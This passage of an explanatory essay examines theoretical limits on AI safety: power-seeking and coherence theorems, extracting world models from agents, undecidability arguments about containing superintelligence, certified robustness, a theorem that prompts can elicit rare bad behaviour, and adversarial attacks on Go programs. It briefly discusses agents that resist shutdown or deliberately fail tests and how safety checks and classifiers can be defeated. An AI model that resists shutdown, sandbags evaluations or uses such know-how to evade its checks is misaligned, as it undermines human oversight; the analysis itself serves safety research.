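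This is a true characterisation result with a conclusion about the inside of the agent, but it guarantees little structure. A machine that takes one action if its input ends in 0 and another if it ends in 1 already has both loops. The condition also concerns unlimited growth, so a robot that will only ever face 1,000 tasks could use the table for its whole service life. The proof doesn't give engineers a way to make an agent safer, and the paper's introduction presents it only as a step towards the larger question.

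### Coherence arguments

According to older arguments, the form of an agent's goals follows from the fact that it doesn't waste resources. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap it likes. After three swaps, it has the fruit it started with and three cents less. Generalising from cases like this, people have argued that any agent that avoids such losses must act as though it were maximising expected utility, the average of some numerical score over the possible outcomes. If so, a sufficiently capable agent of any design would have goals of this form.

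These arguments show that some other strategy "dominates", meaning that it does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. As Wentworth points out in *Selection Theorems*, they don't directly concern selection, so readers also have to assume that selection will favour the better strategy, all else being equal.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that every agent that isn't an expected-utility maximiser will pursue a dominated strategy. Many of the theorems people cite prove that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, but they don't prove that an agent that violates the axioms will pursue a dominated strategy.

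Thornley's main target is the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent either to prefer one of any two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. Someone might have no preference between a concert ticket and an opera ticket, and still have none if the concert seat were slightly worse. She could then swap the better concert ticket for the opera ticket, and the opera ticket for the worse concert ticket, ending up with something she likes less than what she had. Thornley argues that she can avoid this loss by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up the better concert ticket, she would refuse the worse one, and her preferences would remain incomplete.

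Yudkowsky replied that a strategy is also dominated if it passes up free money, even if nobody takes money from the agent. Wentworth and David Lorell made a related point in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). An agent with incomplete preferences resembles a committee whose members can each veto a change. Suppose Ann and Bob form a committee that will receive one of two offers with equal probability. One is worth 10 to Ann and −1 to Bob, and the other is the reverse. The member who would lose vetoes whichever offer arrives. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each can expect ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.5. Such agreements push the committee towards a single set of complete preferences.

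This reply seems right about committees that can foresee their offers and commit themselves. But it describes a pressure on agents, which might not always be strong enough. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen gave a formal rule that lets agents with incomplete preferences avoid dominated strategies.

Rohin Shah had raised a different problem in 2018. Any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can score whole histories. A robot that twitches forever maximises a function that scores 1 for twitching and 0 for everything else. The lookup table maximises one that scores 1 for histories that follow its rows and 0 for all others. In this form the claim is true of every design, but it can't be used to predict behaviour. It can be used that way only if the utility function is limited to a narrower subject, such as how many parcels arrive, and then the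 twitching robot is a counterexample.

Coherence arguments therefore at best describe agents under a particular pressure. The gap Thornley found may be more useful in practice. He has proposed training agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, so that they won't give anything up to prevent a shutdown. This would need only one design that keeps its incomplete preferences, and Arbital's argument is a reason to look for one.

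### What the power-seeking theorems range over

Alexander Turner and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) proves results about most reward functions, so it does not prove Omohundro's claim about every agent design. For example, suppose an agent can either switch itself off or enter a hall that leads to three rooms, and it stays wherever it ends up. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four endings in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to being off in 6 of them and to one of the rooms in the other 18. An optimal agent therefore enters the hall in three quarters of the cases, because the hall gives access to more endings. Turner and colleagues prove similar results wherever an environment has the right kind of symmetry.

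The agent's design plays no part in this, because the proof covers only optimal policies. A planner and a table that were both optimal would do the same thing, at least if there were no ties. But most designs aren't optimal. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes this condition, requiring only that the decision-making process be retargetable, meaning roughly that changing some setting can redirect it from one outcome to another. An agent that picks at random between the two highest-scoring endings qualifies, but a robot that always switches itself off doesn't, since changing its reward doesn't change what it does.

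Both theorems count possible settings, but developers don't choose reward functions at random. An engineer who gives the highest reward to being off has picked one of the 6 cases on purpose. The theorems are a warning that a carelessly chosen reward will often favour keeping options open. They don't establish how often training produces agents that keep their options open, or provide a safety measure.

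### A competence condition for world models

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Richens and colleagues argue that it proves far less than its title claims. Under strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its surroundings as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, and Conant and Ashby count that policy as the model. By this definition, a thermostat that did the same thing in every state could count as having a model.

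The theorem of Richens and colleagues uses a stricter definition. For them, a world model is an approximation, with a known limit on its error, of the probability that an action in one state leads to another state. (Other researchers use the term much more loosely, as Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, explains; it may refer to video generators, simulators or even a policy.)

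Each sub-goal in the goals given to these agents requires the agent to reach an acceptable state or take an acceptable action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can offer a choice between several chains of sub-goals, and its depth is the length of the longest chain.

For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, a form of regret condition. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent sees the full state of its environment and doesn't act at random. They don't assume that it is rational or that it plans.

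### Reading the model off the agent's choices

Suppose a door in the warehouse opens with probability 0.3 whenever the robot pushes it. An investigator doesn't know this number, but she can give the robot goals and watch its first action. She asks it to either sound its horn or flash its lights, and then push the door ten times. If it sounds its horn, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it flashes its lights, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. It has to return to the door between pushes, which it can always do because every state is reachable from every other. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so its choice between horn and lights is a bet on whether the door will open more than k times.

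| k | Chance of at most k openings (horn) | Chance of more than k openings (lights) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

With 10 pushes, a perfect agent flashes its lights for k = 0, 1 and 2 and switches to the horn at k = 3. The algorithm subtracts 0.5 from the switching point and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 2.5/10 = 0.25. With 100 pushes, the agent switches at k = 30, and the estimate is 0.295.

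A less competent agent may switch too early or too late, but not by much. With δ = 0.5, it has to do at least half as well as the best policy. At k = 1 it can't choose the horn, because 0.15 is less than half of 0.85. At k = 2 and k = 3 either choice is good enough. At k = 4 it must choose the horn. The investigator's estimate will therefore be 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35.

She repeats this for each combination of state, action and next state. In general, if p is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

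√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Ten pushes need goals of depth 21, because each push requires two sub-goals and the horn or lights add one more. For the door, with p = 0.3, the bound is as follows:

| Depth n | Largest error, δ = 0.1 | Largest error, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.153 | 0.458 |
| 201 | 0.048 | 0.145 |
| 2,001 | 0.015 | 0.046 |

Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode a good model if it achieves that rate on very long goals. The proof requires competence only at the n or so goals of depth n that the investigator uses to estimate each probability.

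The error bound is less useful for rare events. If an action has one chance in a thousand of breaking the robot's arm, the bound at depth 201 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.003, three times the probability of the break, so a model that left out the danger altogether would be within the bound. To guarantee an error below 0.0001, the agent would have to be competent at goals with about 222,000 sub-goals. This is a serious limit for safety, since the events that people most want to predict are often rare.

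A lookup table that met the theorem's condition would also contain a world model, because the investigator uses only the robot's choices. "Contain" here means that the policy determines the model. Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent has a part that represents the world or that it uses one to plan. Their result can cover so many designs because its conclusion is about the policy.

The condition also refers to the real environment, which distinguishes this result from the theorems behind coherence arguments. Those theorems can assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random and may have learned nothing. An agent that succeeds at long goals in the actual warehouse must have policies that reflect how the door behaves. If the agent were competent only by the standards of its own mistaken beliefs, the same procedure would recover those beliefs instead.

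### Why short-horizon agents escape

The bound guarantees nothing at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better there. They consider a myopic agent, which is perfect at goals it must reach on the next step. Suppose the door is equally likely to open whether the robot pushes with its left arm or its right. If the goal is an open door, always using the left arm is optimal, whether the door opens 1% of the time or 99%. The policy is the same in both worlds, so nobody could work out the probability from it.

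A myopic agent only has to know which action is best, but an agent with longer-term goals has to compare how likely quite different plans are to succeed, and this reveals what it knows.

The kind of generality matters as well as the length of the goals. Suppose a motor in a building overheats and a warning lamp comes on in the same step. A robot that stays in that building can plan well without knowing whether the heat switches on the lamp or the lamp heats the motor, but it needs to know if it moves to a building where someone has disconnected the lamp. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that agents that adapt to a large enough set of changes in their environment must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

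### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of their procedure in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten agents for each amount of training. They then estimated the world's probabilities from the agents' choices. These are some of the average errors:

| Depth parameter | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
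|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

More training reduced the error throughout, while lengthening the goals beyond about 50 made little difference. The remaining error probably came from what the agents had failed to learn. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The procedure still worked because they did well on average.

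The experiment is weaker evidence for the larger claim by Richens and colleagues that a general agent can't be built without learning an internal model. This claim contradicts Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal models because the world is its own best model. The agents in the experiment were model-based, meaning that each learned a model from its data and planned with it, so the procedure recovered a model only from agents already known to have one. A test on agents trained without an explicit model would have been more informative.

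Richens and colleagues also hope that the result will help with safety. Several proposals for safe AI need an accurate model of the environment to check an agent's plans before it carries them out, and people may be unable to build such a model themselves. The proof includes a procedure for extracting one from a capable agent, and the model would get better as the agent did.

The method isn't yet a practical safety measure. The small world has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations to estimate, and a robot with a camera would have far more. The investigator also chooses the goals, so she learns how the world works but not what the agent would do if left to itself. An agent that deliberately failed at some of the test goals would also break the competence condition. The agents in the experiment failed by accident, so the results give little reason to trust the method with agents that fail on purpose.

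### Agents that act at random or can't see everything

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* removes two of the assumptions. If the agent may act at random, the investigator either asks many times or reads the probabilities directly, then looks for the point where the agent becomes more likely to choose the horn than the lights. This works only if δ is less than ½. An agent that always tossed a coin between horn and lights would have at least half the best chance of success whatever k was, and the investigator would learn nothing from its choices.

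With n now standing for the number of pushes, the bound on the error is

√[2p(1 − p)L / n] + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln[2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ)].

For the door, with 100 pushes and δ = 0.1, this comes to 0.074, compared with 0.048 for an agent that doesn't act at random. At δ = 0.4 the figures are 0.109 and 0.059. An agent that uses randomness can have a less exact model, but it still needs one.

The paper also shows that much simpler goals are enough. If an agent is perfect at them, the investigator can offer it a choice between only two chains, such as "the door opens on the next push" and "the door stays shut for the next three pushes". The first has a chance of 0.3 and the second 0.7³ = 0.343, so the robot chooses the second. If the second chain is extended to four pushes, its chance falls to 0.24, and the robot chooses the first. The investigator can work out from these two choices alone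 that the door opens on between 27.6% and 31.8% of pushes. An agent needs less general competence to qualify, so the claim covers more agents.

The extension to partly hidden environments holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent. A robot that can't see the door can still move at random until it happens to push the door, and with no time limit it will eventually do so as often as the goal requires. It may not find out that it has achieved the goal. The robot needs knowledge only for its first decision, between horn and lights.

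This happens because the goals refer to the true state of the world. If they referred only to what the robot observes, a robot that always observed the same thing could be perfect without knowing anything about the door. The paper leaves open which probabilities an investigator could recover in that case. According to the paper, the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, because moving at random would no longer be good enough.

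## Checking the safety of every possible program

Mathematical results, the oldest from 1936, prove that no single program can read the code of any other program and always correctly output "safe" or "unsafe". A regulator might prefer such a safety checker to the theorem about world models because the theorem covers only designs that meet one condition, while the checker would cover designs with nothing in common. Several papers conclude from these results that nobody can verify or contain advanced AI, but that doesn't follow.

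### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

It can be hard to tell whether a program will finish or run forever. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program that checks these numbers in order and stops at the first exception will halt only if the conjecture is false. Running the program may not settle the question, because even after a year we can't rule out that it will stop the next day.

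The halting problem is to write a program that takes any program and any input and always determines correctly whether that program would halt on that input. Alan Turing proved that no such halting checker exists. Suppose one did. We could then write a program called Contrary, which reads the text of a program and uses the checker to determine whether that program would halt if given its own text as input. If the checker outputs "halts", Contrary loops forever, and if it outputs "runs forever", Contrary halts. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever the checker outputs, so the checker is wrong.

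As with the two doors, the order of "for every" and "there is" matters. For every program and input, there is a checker that gets that one case right, because one program can always print "halts", another can always print "runs forever", and one of these two must be right. Turing proved that there is no single checker that gets every case right.

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's behaviour, meaning what it outputs, if anything, for each input. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no checker can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, so a checker can easily decide whether a program has fewer than 100 lines. A planner and a lookup table with the same policy share every property the theorem covers, although a checker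 could tell their code apart.

### From a safety checker to a halting checker

To see why safety falls under these results, suppose a checker can read any robot controller and decide whether it will ever drive after the operator has pressed stop. Someone who wants to know whether a program T halts on an input I could write this controller:

1. Stand still and run T on I.
2. When T has finished, drive, and ignore the stop button.

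The first step is only calculation, so it does no harm. The robot reaches the second step only if T halts, so the controller is unsafe if T halts and safe if T runs forever. A safety checker that worked for every program could therefore determine whether T halts, without anyone running the controller. No program can do this for every T, so no such safety checker can exist.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used this reduction with "harms humans" in place of "drives". They call a program harmful on a given input if running it on that input will harm humans. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Their proof covers every program and every input. To apply it to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine must be able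 to simulate any program and has at least one operation that harms humans.

The title claims more than they proved. Their definition of containment requires the controller to let every harmless program act. A controller that blocks every harmful program and a few harmless ones therefore fails the definition, even though it contains the danger.

The assumption about simulation is also too weak to support the reduction. A laptop bolted to the robot but not connected to its motor can run T on I, or any other program that fits in its memory, without ever making the robot drive. The reduction needs a machine that not only runs T but also does harm once T halts. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) makes a similar unsupported inference when it argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. A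 computer that can run any program is still perfectly predictable while it runs a simple one.

Alfonseca and colleagues narrowed their claim between versions. The 2016 abstract of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* calls "such containment" impossible in principle, while the published version says "total containment". The published version also allows for approximate solutions, with an error rate that can be arbitrarily small but never zero. That limit still applies only to a checker for arbitrary programs. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which treats powerful AI systems as uncontainable, notes that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

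### Systems that never make a false claim

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, start from a different definition. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may say "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI system if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be all three.

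In the simplest case, a system A always answers when asked whether a program is sure to finish. Let G be a program that asks A about G itself. If A answers "it finishes", G loops forever, and otherwise G stops at once. A safe system can't answer "it finishes", because giving that answer would make it false, so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can conclude from this argument that G finishes, even though A can't give that answer.

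This proof covers every design, since for any system A it constructs a program that A cannot check. But that program refers to A itself, and Panigrahy and Sharan accept that A could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. People can check the program because they are outside A, and their proof relies on their trust that A is safe. Another AI system that assumed A was safe could give the same proof.

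"Safe" also has an unusual meaning here, since it depends only on whether a system's answers are correct. A silent robot could run people over and still count as safe, whereas a chatbot would be unsafe if it misstated the population of Finland. The 2026 conference version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* by Panigrahy and Sharan, fixes most of this by renaming safety "accuracy" and AGI "human-level reasoning". It also defines trust relative to a particular group of people. A new theorem covers systems that check whether programs ever enter "harmful" states, but accuracy is still a property of the checker's answers.

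### Building one program

A developer needs only one safe program and a proof that it is safe, not a way to decide whether arbitrary programs are safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compares this to proving Pythagoras' theorem, which is possible even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

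The simplest case is a controller whose entire code is an instruction to output "stop". It ignores its input, so reading that one line is enough to prove that it never outputs "drive". Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricting attention to manageable programs, partly because a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any program. But the one-line controller can be written in such a language too, and is still easy to check. Their other reason, that the machine would take the state of the whole world as input, is better because large inputs do make checking harder.

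A more useful controller might have 20 bits of state, meaning everything it remembers fits in 20 zeros and ones. It can be in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states. A computer can test every state with each of the 128 radio readings that mean "stop" in the first warehouse, and confirm that the controller always outputs "stop". There are 134,217,728 cases to test, which takes about an eighth of a second at a billion cases per second.

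The halting problem is also decidable for this controller. If it runs for 1,048,576 steps without new input and hasn't halted, it must have been in some state twice, so it will repeat the same steps forever.

Each extra bit doubles the number of states, so this method soon becomes useless:

| Bits of state | Number of states | Time to visit each once, at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 millisecond |
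| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 60 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 80 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |

A kilobyte of memory has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible states. Limiting the program's length instead of its memory is no substitute, because a short program can run for a very long time. Alfonseca and colleagues cite a machine with five states in its program and an unlimited tape, which halts after 47,176,870 steps. One with six states runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

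There is also no general shortcut for programs with a time limit. For any accurate, trusted, deterministic system and any limit T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that people can easily prove won't halt within T steps, but the system has to run for nearly T steps to confirm this. Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete, which would place it among problems with no known fast method for all cases. Like the other results, this would concern the worst case over many policies, so it wouldn't show that a particular developer's policy is hard to verify.

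### Proofs that don't visit every state

Developers can avoid most of this work if they design the program with the proof in mind. For example, the circuit that cuts the motor on a stop signal is a gate between the planner and the motor. The proof that the robot stops whenever channel 3 is on is about two lines long, even if the planner has billions of parameters. It assumes only that the planner can't change or delay the gate.

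*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment by a judge function, which takes an input and an output and returns true or false. A model is aligned if the judge accepts its output on every input. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, as long as the judge accepts some behaviour and rejects some. But a developer can run the judge on each output and replace any it rejects with one it accepts. The combined system is aligned by construction, provided that the model and the judge always finish.

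Melo and colleagues recognise that writing the judge is the hard part. A judge that checks only whether the motor stops when a stop signal arrives would approve the robot that looks 14 steps ahead, because no signal reaches the robot behind the shelving.

They also claim that if a system is guaranteed to halt, its alignment becomes decidable. This is true if its inputs have a fixed length, because a computer can then try them all. Their example, a neural network whose input has L bits, has 2^L possible inputs. But a guarantee of halting isn't enough if inputs can be any length. Consider a program that takes a number n of any size, runs T on I for n steps, and outputs "drive" if T has halted by then and "stop" if it hasn't. This program always halts, but it outputs "stop" for every n exactly when T never halts on I, so deciding whether it is safe on every input would require solving the halting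 problem.

### Programs that run other programs

The reply works when the developer knows which program she has to prove safe. If the warehouse company lets customers upload scripts that drive the robot directly, a customer could upload the two-step controller that runs T and then drives. The robot's own software is fixed, but proving it safe for every upload means deciding whether arbitrary programs are safe.

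An AI agent that writes and runs its own code raises the same problem. CSER suggests engineering systems so that they don't execute arbitrary subroutines, and doubts that superhuman ability at the tasks people face would require it. But coding agents are useful largely because they run code that nobody has seen before, and a ban would take that away. A weaker restriction would let the script compute anything but require its commands to pass through the gate. The engineer then needs to prove only that the gate works and that the script has no other way to reach the motor.

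A guarantee that a program halts can also be lost when the program is called repeatedly. A language model that produces at most a fixed number of words per reply always finishes, but a program that keeps calling it until it declares the task complete may not. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. This restores the guarantee of halting, but the final state must also be safe, since a robot that halts in front of a fire exit could block people's escape.

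### Judging successors

A system that rewrites itself, or chooses its replacement, has to judge programs its developers never saw. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to this case. He considers a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule will preserve that program's safety status. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

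This conclusion is too strong, because one of his conditions is that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A developer can choose a rule that never does. For example, a robot could learn a new route every night while the gate stays in place. Its behaviour would keep changing, but the proof about the gate would still hold after each change.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues against Melo and colleagues that checking one finite system isn't enough if it can turn into another. He points out that no algorithm can decide safety across all possible finite systems. For the 20-bit controller, however, any rewriting that stays within those 20 bits is a change of state, and the engineer has already checked every state. The objection is stronger when a system can acquire memory or design new hardware, since no fixed limit then covers everything it might become.

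Requiring every new program to come with a proof of its safety, an approach known as proof-carrying code, is a restriction that still allows open-ended change. Deciding whether an arbitrary program is safe may be impossible, but checking a finished proof is mechanical and always ends. The checker can also stay small and fixed, no matter how complicated the system that found the proof is. This weakens Gumbau Mezquita's argument that a supervisor must be as general as the AI it supervises, and so just as hard to verify. He correctly counts such restrictions as sacrifices of generality.

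By Rice's theorem, any checker that always gives an answer and never accepts an unsafe program must reject some safe ones. Suppose a robot's proposed new controller obeys the stop button unless it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is true, this controller is safe. Without a proof of the conjecture, the checker should still reject it, and the robot will keep using the old controller.

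## Safe behaviour on every input

An engineer could test the warehouse controller with eight radio channels on all 256 of its possible readings. Nobody can do the same for a robot with a camera. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, each from 0 to 255, so there are more than 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ possible images. Even if the robot, its goal and its building stay the same and only the input varies, "safe on every input" could refer to any of these sets:

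| Inputs covered | Example for the robot's camera | What determines the set |
|---|---|---|
| all possible inputs | any image at all, including random static | the size of the image |
| inputs within a set distance of a normal one | a view of the aisle with slightly different pixels | the distance someone chooses |
| inputs that a given adversary can find | a box with RESUME on its label | the adversary's skill, budget and access to the robot |
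| inputs that the system meets or produces by itself | ordinary working days, and scenes the robot imagines while it plans | the world and the system's own search |

An input can belong to one of these sets and not another. The RESUME label is easy to think of, but it changes the image a great deal. Some tiny pixel change that no one ever discovers might also make the robot fail.

Random testing is weak evidence of how a system behaves on inputs that somebody chooses. If one image in 10¹⁰⁰ makes the robot ignore an instruction to stop, random tests will practically never include one, but a person who understands the robot might produce one in an afternoon. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) makes this point about computer systems in general, and adds that the optimisation matters more than the adversary, because any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes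 can push a system into states its designers never imagined. Researchers call a system adversarially robust if it behaves well even on inputs chosen to make it fail.

### A certificate for small changes

A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers have proposed many defences that worked only until someone tried a stronger attack. A certificate is more ambitious, because it proves that no change up to a certain size can alter the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived one for a method that works with any classifier:

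1. Take a classifier f and an image x, with the numbers in the image rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
2. Make many copies of x, and add random noise to every number in every copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
3. Run f on all the copies and count its answers.
4. Return the most common answer. The procedure as a whole is a new, "smoothed" classifier, g.
5. Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every image closer to x than

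R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding pixel values. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

To see where the formula comes from, imagine an adversary who moves the image by a distance d. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but after a small move the new cloud still overlaps most of the old one. We know nothing about f except that it answers A on 99% of the old cloud. In the worst case, f switches from A to the rival answer at a flat boundary that lies straight across the direction of the move. The share of copies that still get the answer A is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard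 normal variable is below z:

| Distance d | Share of copies still classified as A, in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1.0 | 63% |
| 1.16 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 25% |

Below 50%, g switches to the rival answer. The two probabilities alone cannot establish a radius larger than R, because at any distance beyond R, some classifier with the same probabilities changes its answer.

The certificate doesn't depend on how f works inside, so f could be a neural network of any size or a lookup table. It therefore applies to every design, but only over a small region of inputs.

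In practice, nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the user estimates it from samples, and the certificate holds only with high probability. If f classifies all of 1,000 noisy copies as A, then with 99.9% confidence p_A is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of about 1.23 when σ is 0.5. With 100,000 copies, all classified as A, the radius is still only about 1.9.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but it also makes images harder to recognise. These were the best results in 2019 on ImageNet, a standard test of photo recognition where random guessing is right 0.1% of the time:

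| Radius | Images with a correct, certified answer | Accuracy of the same classifier without any attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Certificates later improved. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that DensePure, one of the best methods at the time, had a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 77.8% at one radius and 54.6% at three times that radius. The best ordinary classifier was right on 91.0% of unaltered images. The 54.6% figure is also lower than the 62% that AlexNet, an early neural network, achieved on unaltered images in 2012.

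### What lies outside the radius

A radius of 1.16 is small. If an adversary changes every number in a 224 by 224 colour image by one step out of 255, no one will see the difference, but the image moves by √150,528/255, or about 1.52, so the certificate no longer applies. If someone prints RESUME on a box and this changes 6,000 of the numbers by half their range, the image moves by 0.5 × √6,000, or about 39, more than thirty times the certified distance. Turning the camera slightly can also move the image a long way, because almost every pixel changes.

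The certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the robot's classifier mistakes a box label for a floor sign on 99% of the noisy copies, the wrong answer still gets a certificate with a radius of 1.16.

Text adds another difficulty because small changes in spelling can make large changes in meaning. "Do not move" and "Do now move" differ by one letter, but a robot should respond to them differently, so it would be wrong to promise the same response to all similar strings. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that in 2023 nobody had an effective defence against unrestricted changes except in toy problems, and that there was evidence that protecting against one kind of change can weaken protection against another.

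### Behaviours that keep some probability

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, if training makes a bad behaviour rare in a language model but doesn't remove it, some prompt will bring it out.

They score every sentence for a behaviour such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They then treat the model's probability distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

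P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The theorem has these conditions:

- The weight α of the bad component is above zero, though it can be tiny.
- In text that P₋ produces, each further sentence is more typical of P₋ than of P₊. The average logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities is more than β, however long the text already is.
- The average score of P₋ is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.

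It follows that for any ε above zero there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε. The number of sentences the prompt needs is

(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4].

The weights α and 1 − α apply only before the model has received any text. Each sentence of a prompt is evidence about which component the text comes from, and a well-chosen sentence multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by about e^β. If α is one in a billion and β is 5, each such sentence multiplies the odds by about 148, so they are about 0.5 to 1 after four sentences and about 72 to 1 after five. The formula gives a similar answer of 4.9 sentences for ε = 0.1.

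Any method that only makes a behaviour rarer therefore gives little protection. If training makes α a thousand times smaller, the prompt needs only 1.4 more sentences. Generating 1,000 replies and always picking the best one also adds only 1.4 sentences. Starting every conversation with a fixed instruction to behave well helps more, because the length of the prompt that overcomes it grows in proportion to the length of the instruction.

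Contrary to the abstract's claim, the theorem doesn't cover every behaviour with a finite probability. For example, a model might roll a million-sided die before each sentence and be rude only if it rolls a 1, whatever the prompt. Rudeness would always have a positive probability, but no prompt would make it more likely. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because no part of the mixture is persistently rude. It applies to models that have something like a rude character who, once present, stays rude. This is an assumption about the model, though a plausible one for a system trained on text by many kinds of people.

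Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract such components from a real model, so they used stand-ins. They trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to show a bad behaviour and treated the ordinary version as the well-behaved component. From these they estimated that misbehaviour would appear after about three sentences, which was close to what happened. They also found that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the version without safety training. This hints that training on human feedback might make bad behaviour both rarer and easier to bring out, though they leave that as a conjecture. The behaviours they tested, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, were far from catastrophic.

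The theorem also assumes a model with fixed weights whose output goes straight to the user. A gate between the model and the outside world, like the circuit that cuts the robot's motor, would still block any unsafe output it can detect, no matter how the prompt has changed the model's probabilities.

### Superhuman players that lose to a specialist

The board game Go looked like a good place for robustness to emerge from greater capability alone. The best programs are far better than any human, each turn offers only a limited set of moves, and every game is against an opponent who is trying to win.

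Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained opponents solely to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponents won more than 97% of games against a version with enough search to be superhuman, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, far more than it needs to beat the best human players.

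The specialised opponents played Go so badly that amateurs could beat them, yet they beat KataGo, which beats professionals. Calling KataGo strong describes its results against ordinary players. The specialised opponents led it into positions that rarely arise in those games, where it made blunders that a human would avoid.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then studied whether known defences could repair the weakness. They didn't demand perfect play in every position. They wanted a program that avoids losing blunders no human would make, that is expensive to train an opponent against, and that can overcome its weaknesses by thinking for longer. Each defence failed against opponents trained after the defence was in place:

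| Defence | Result against earlier opponents | Result against a newly trained opponent |
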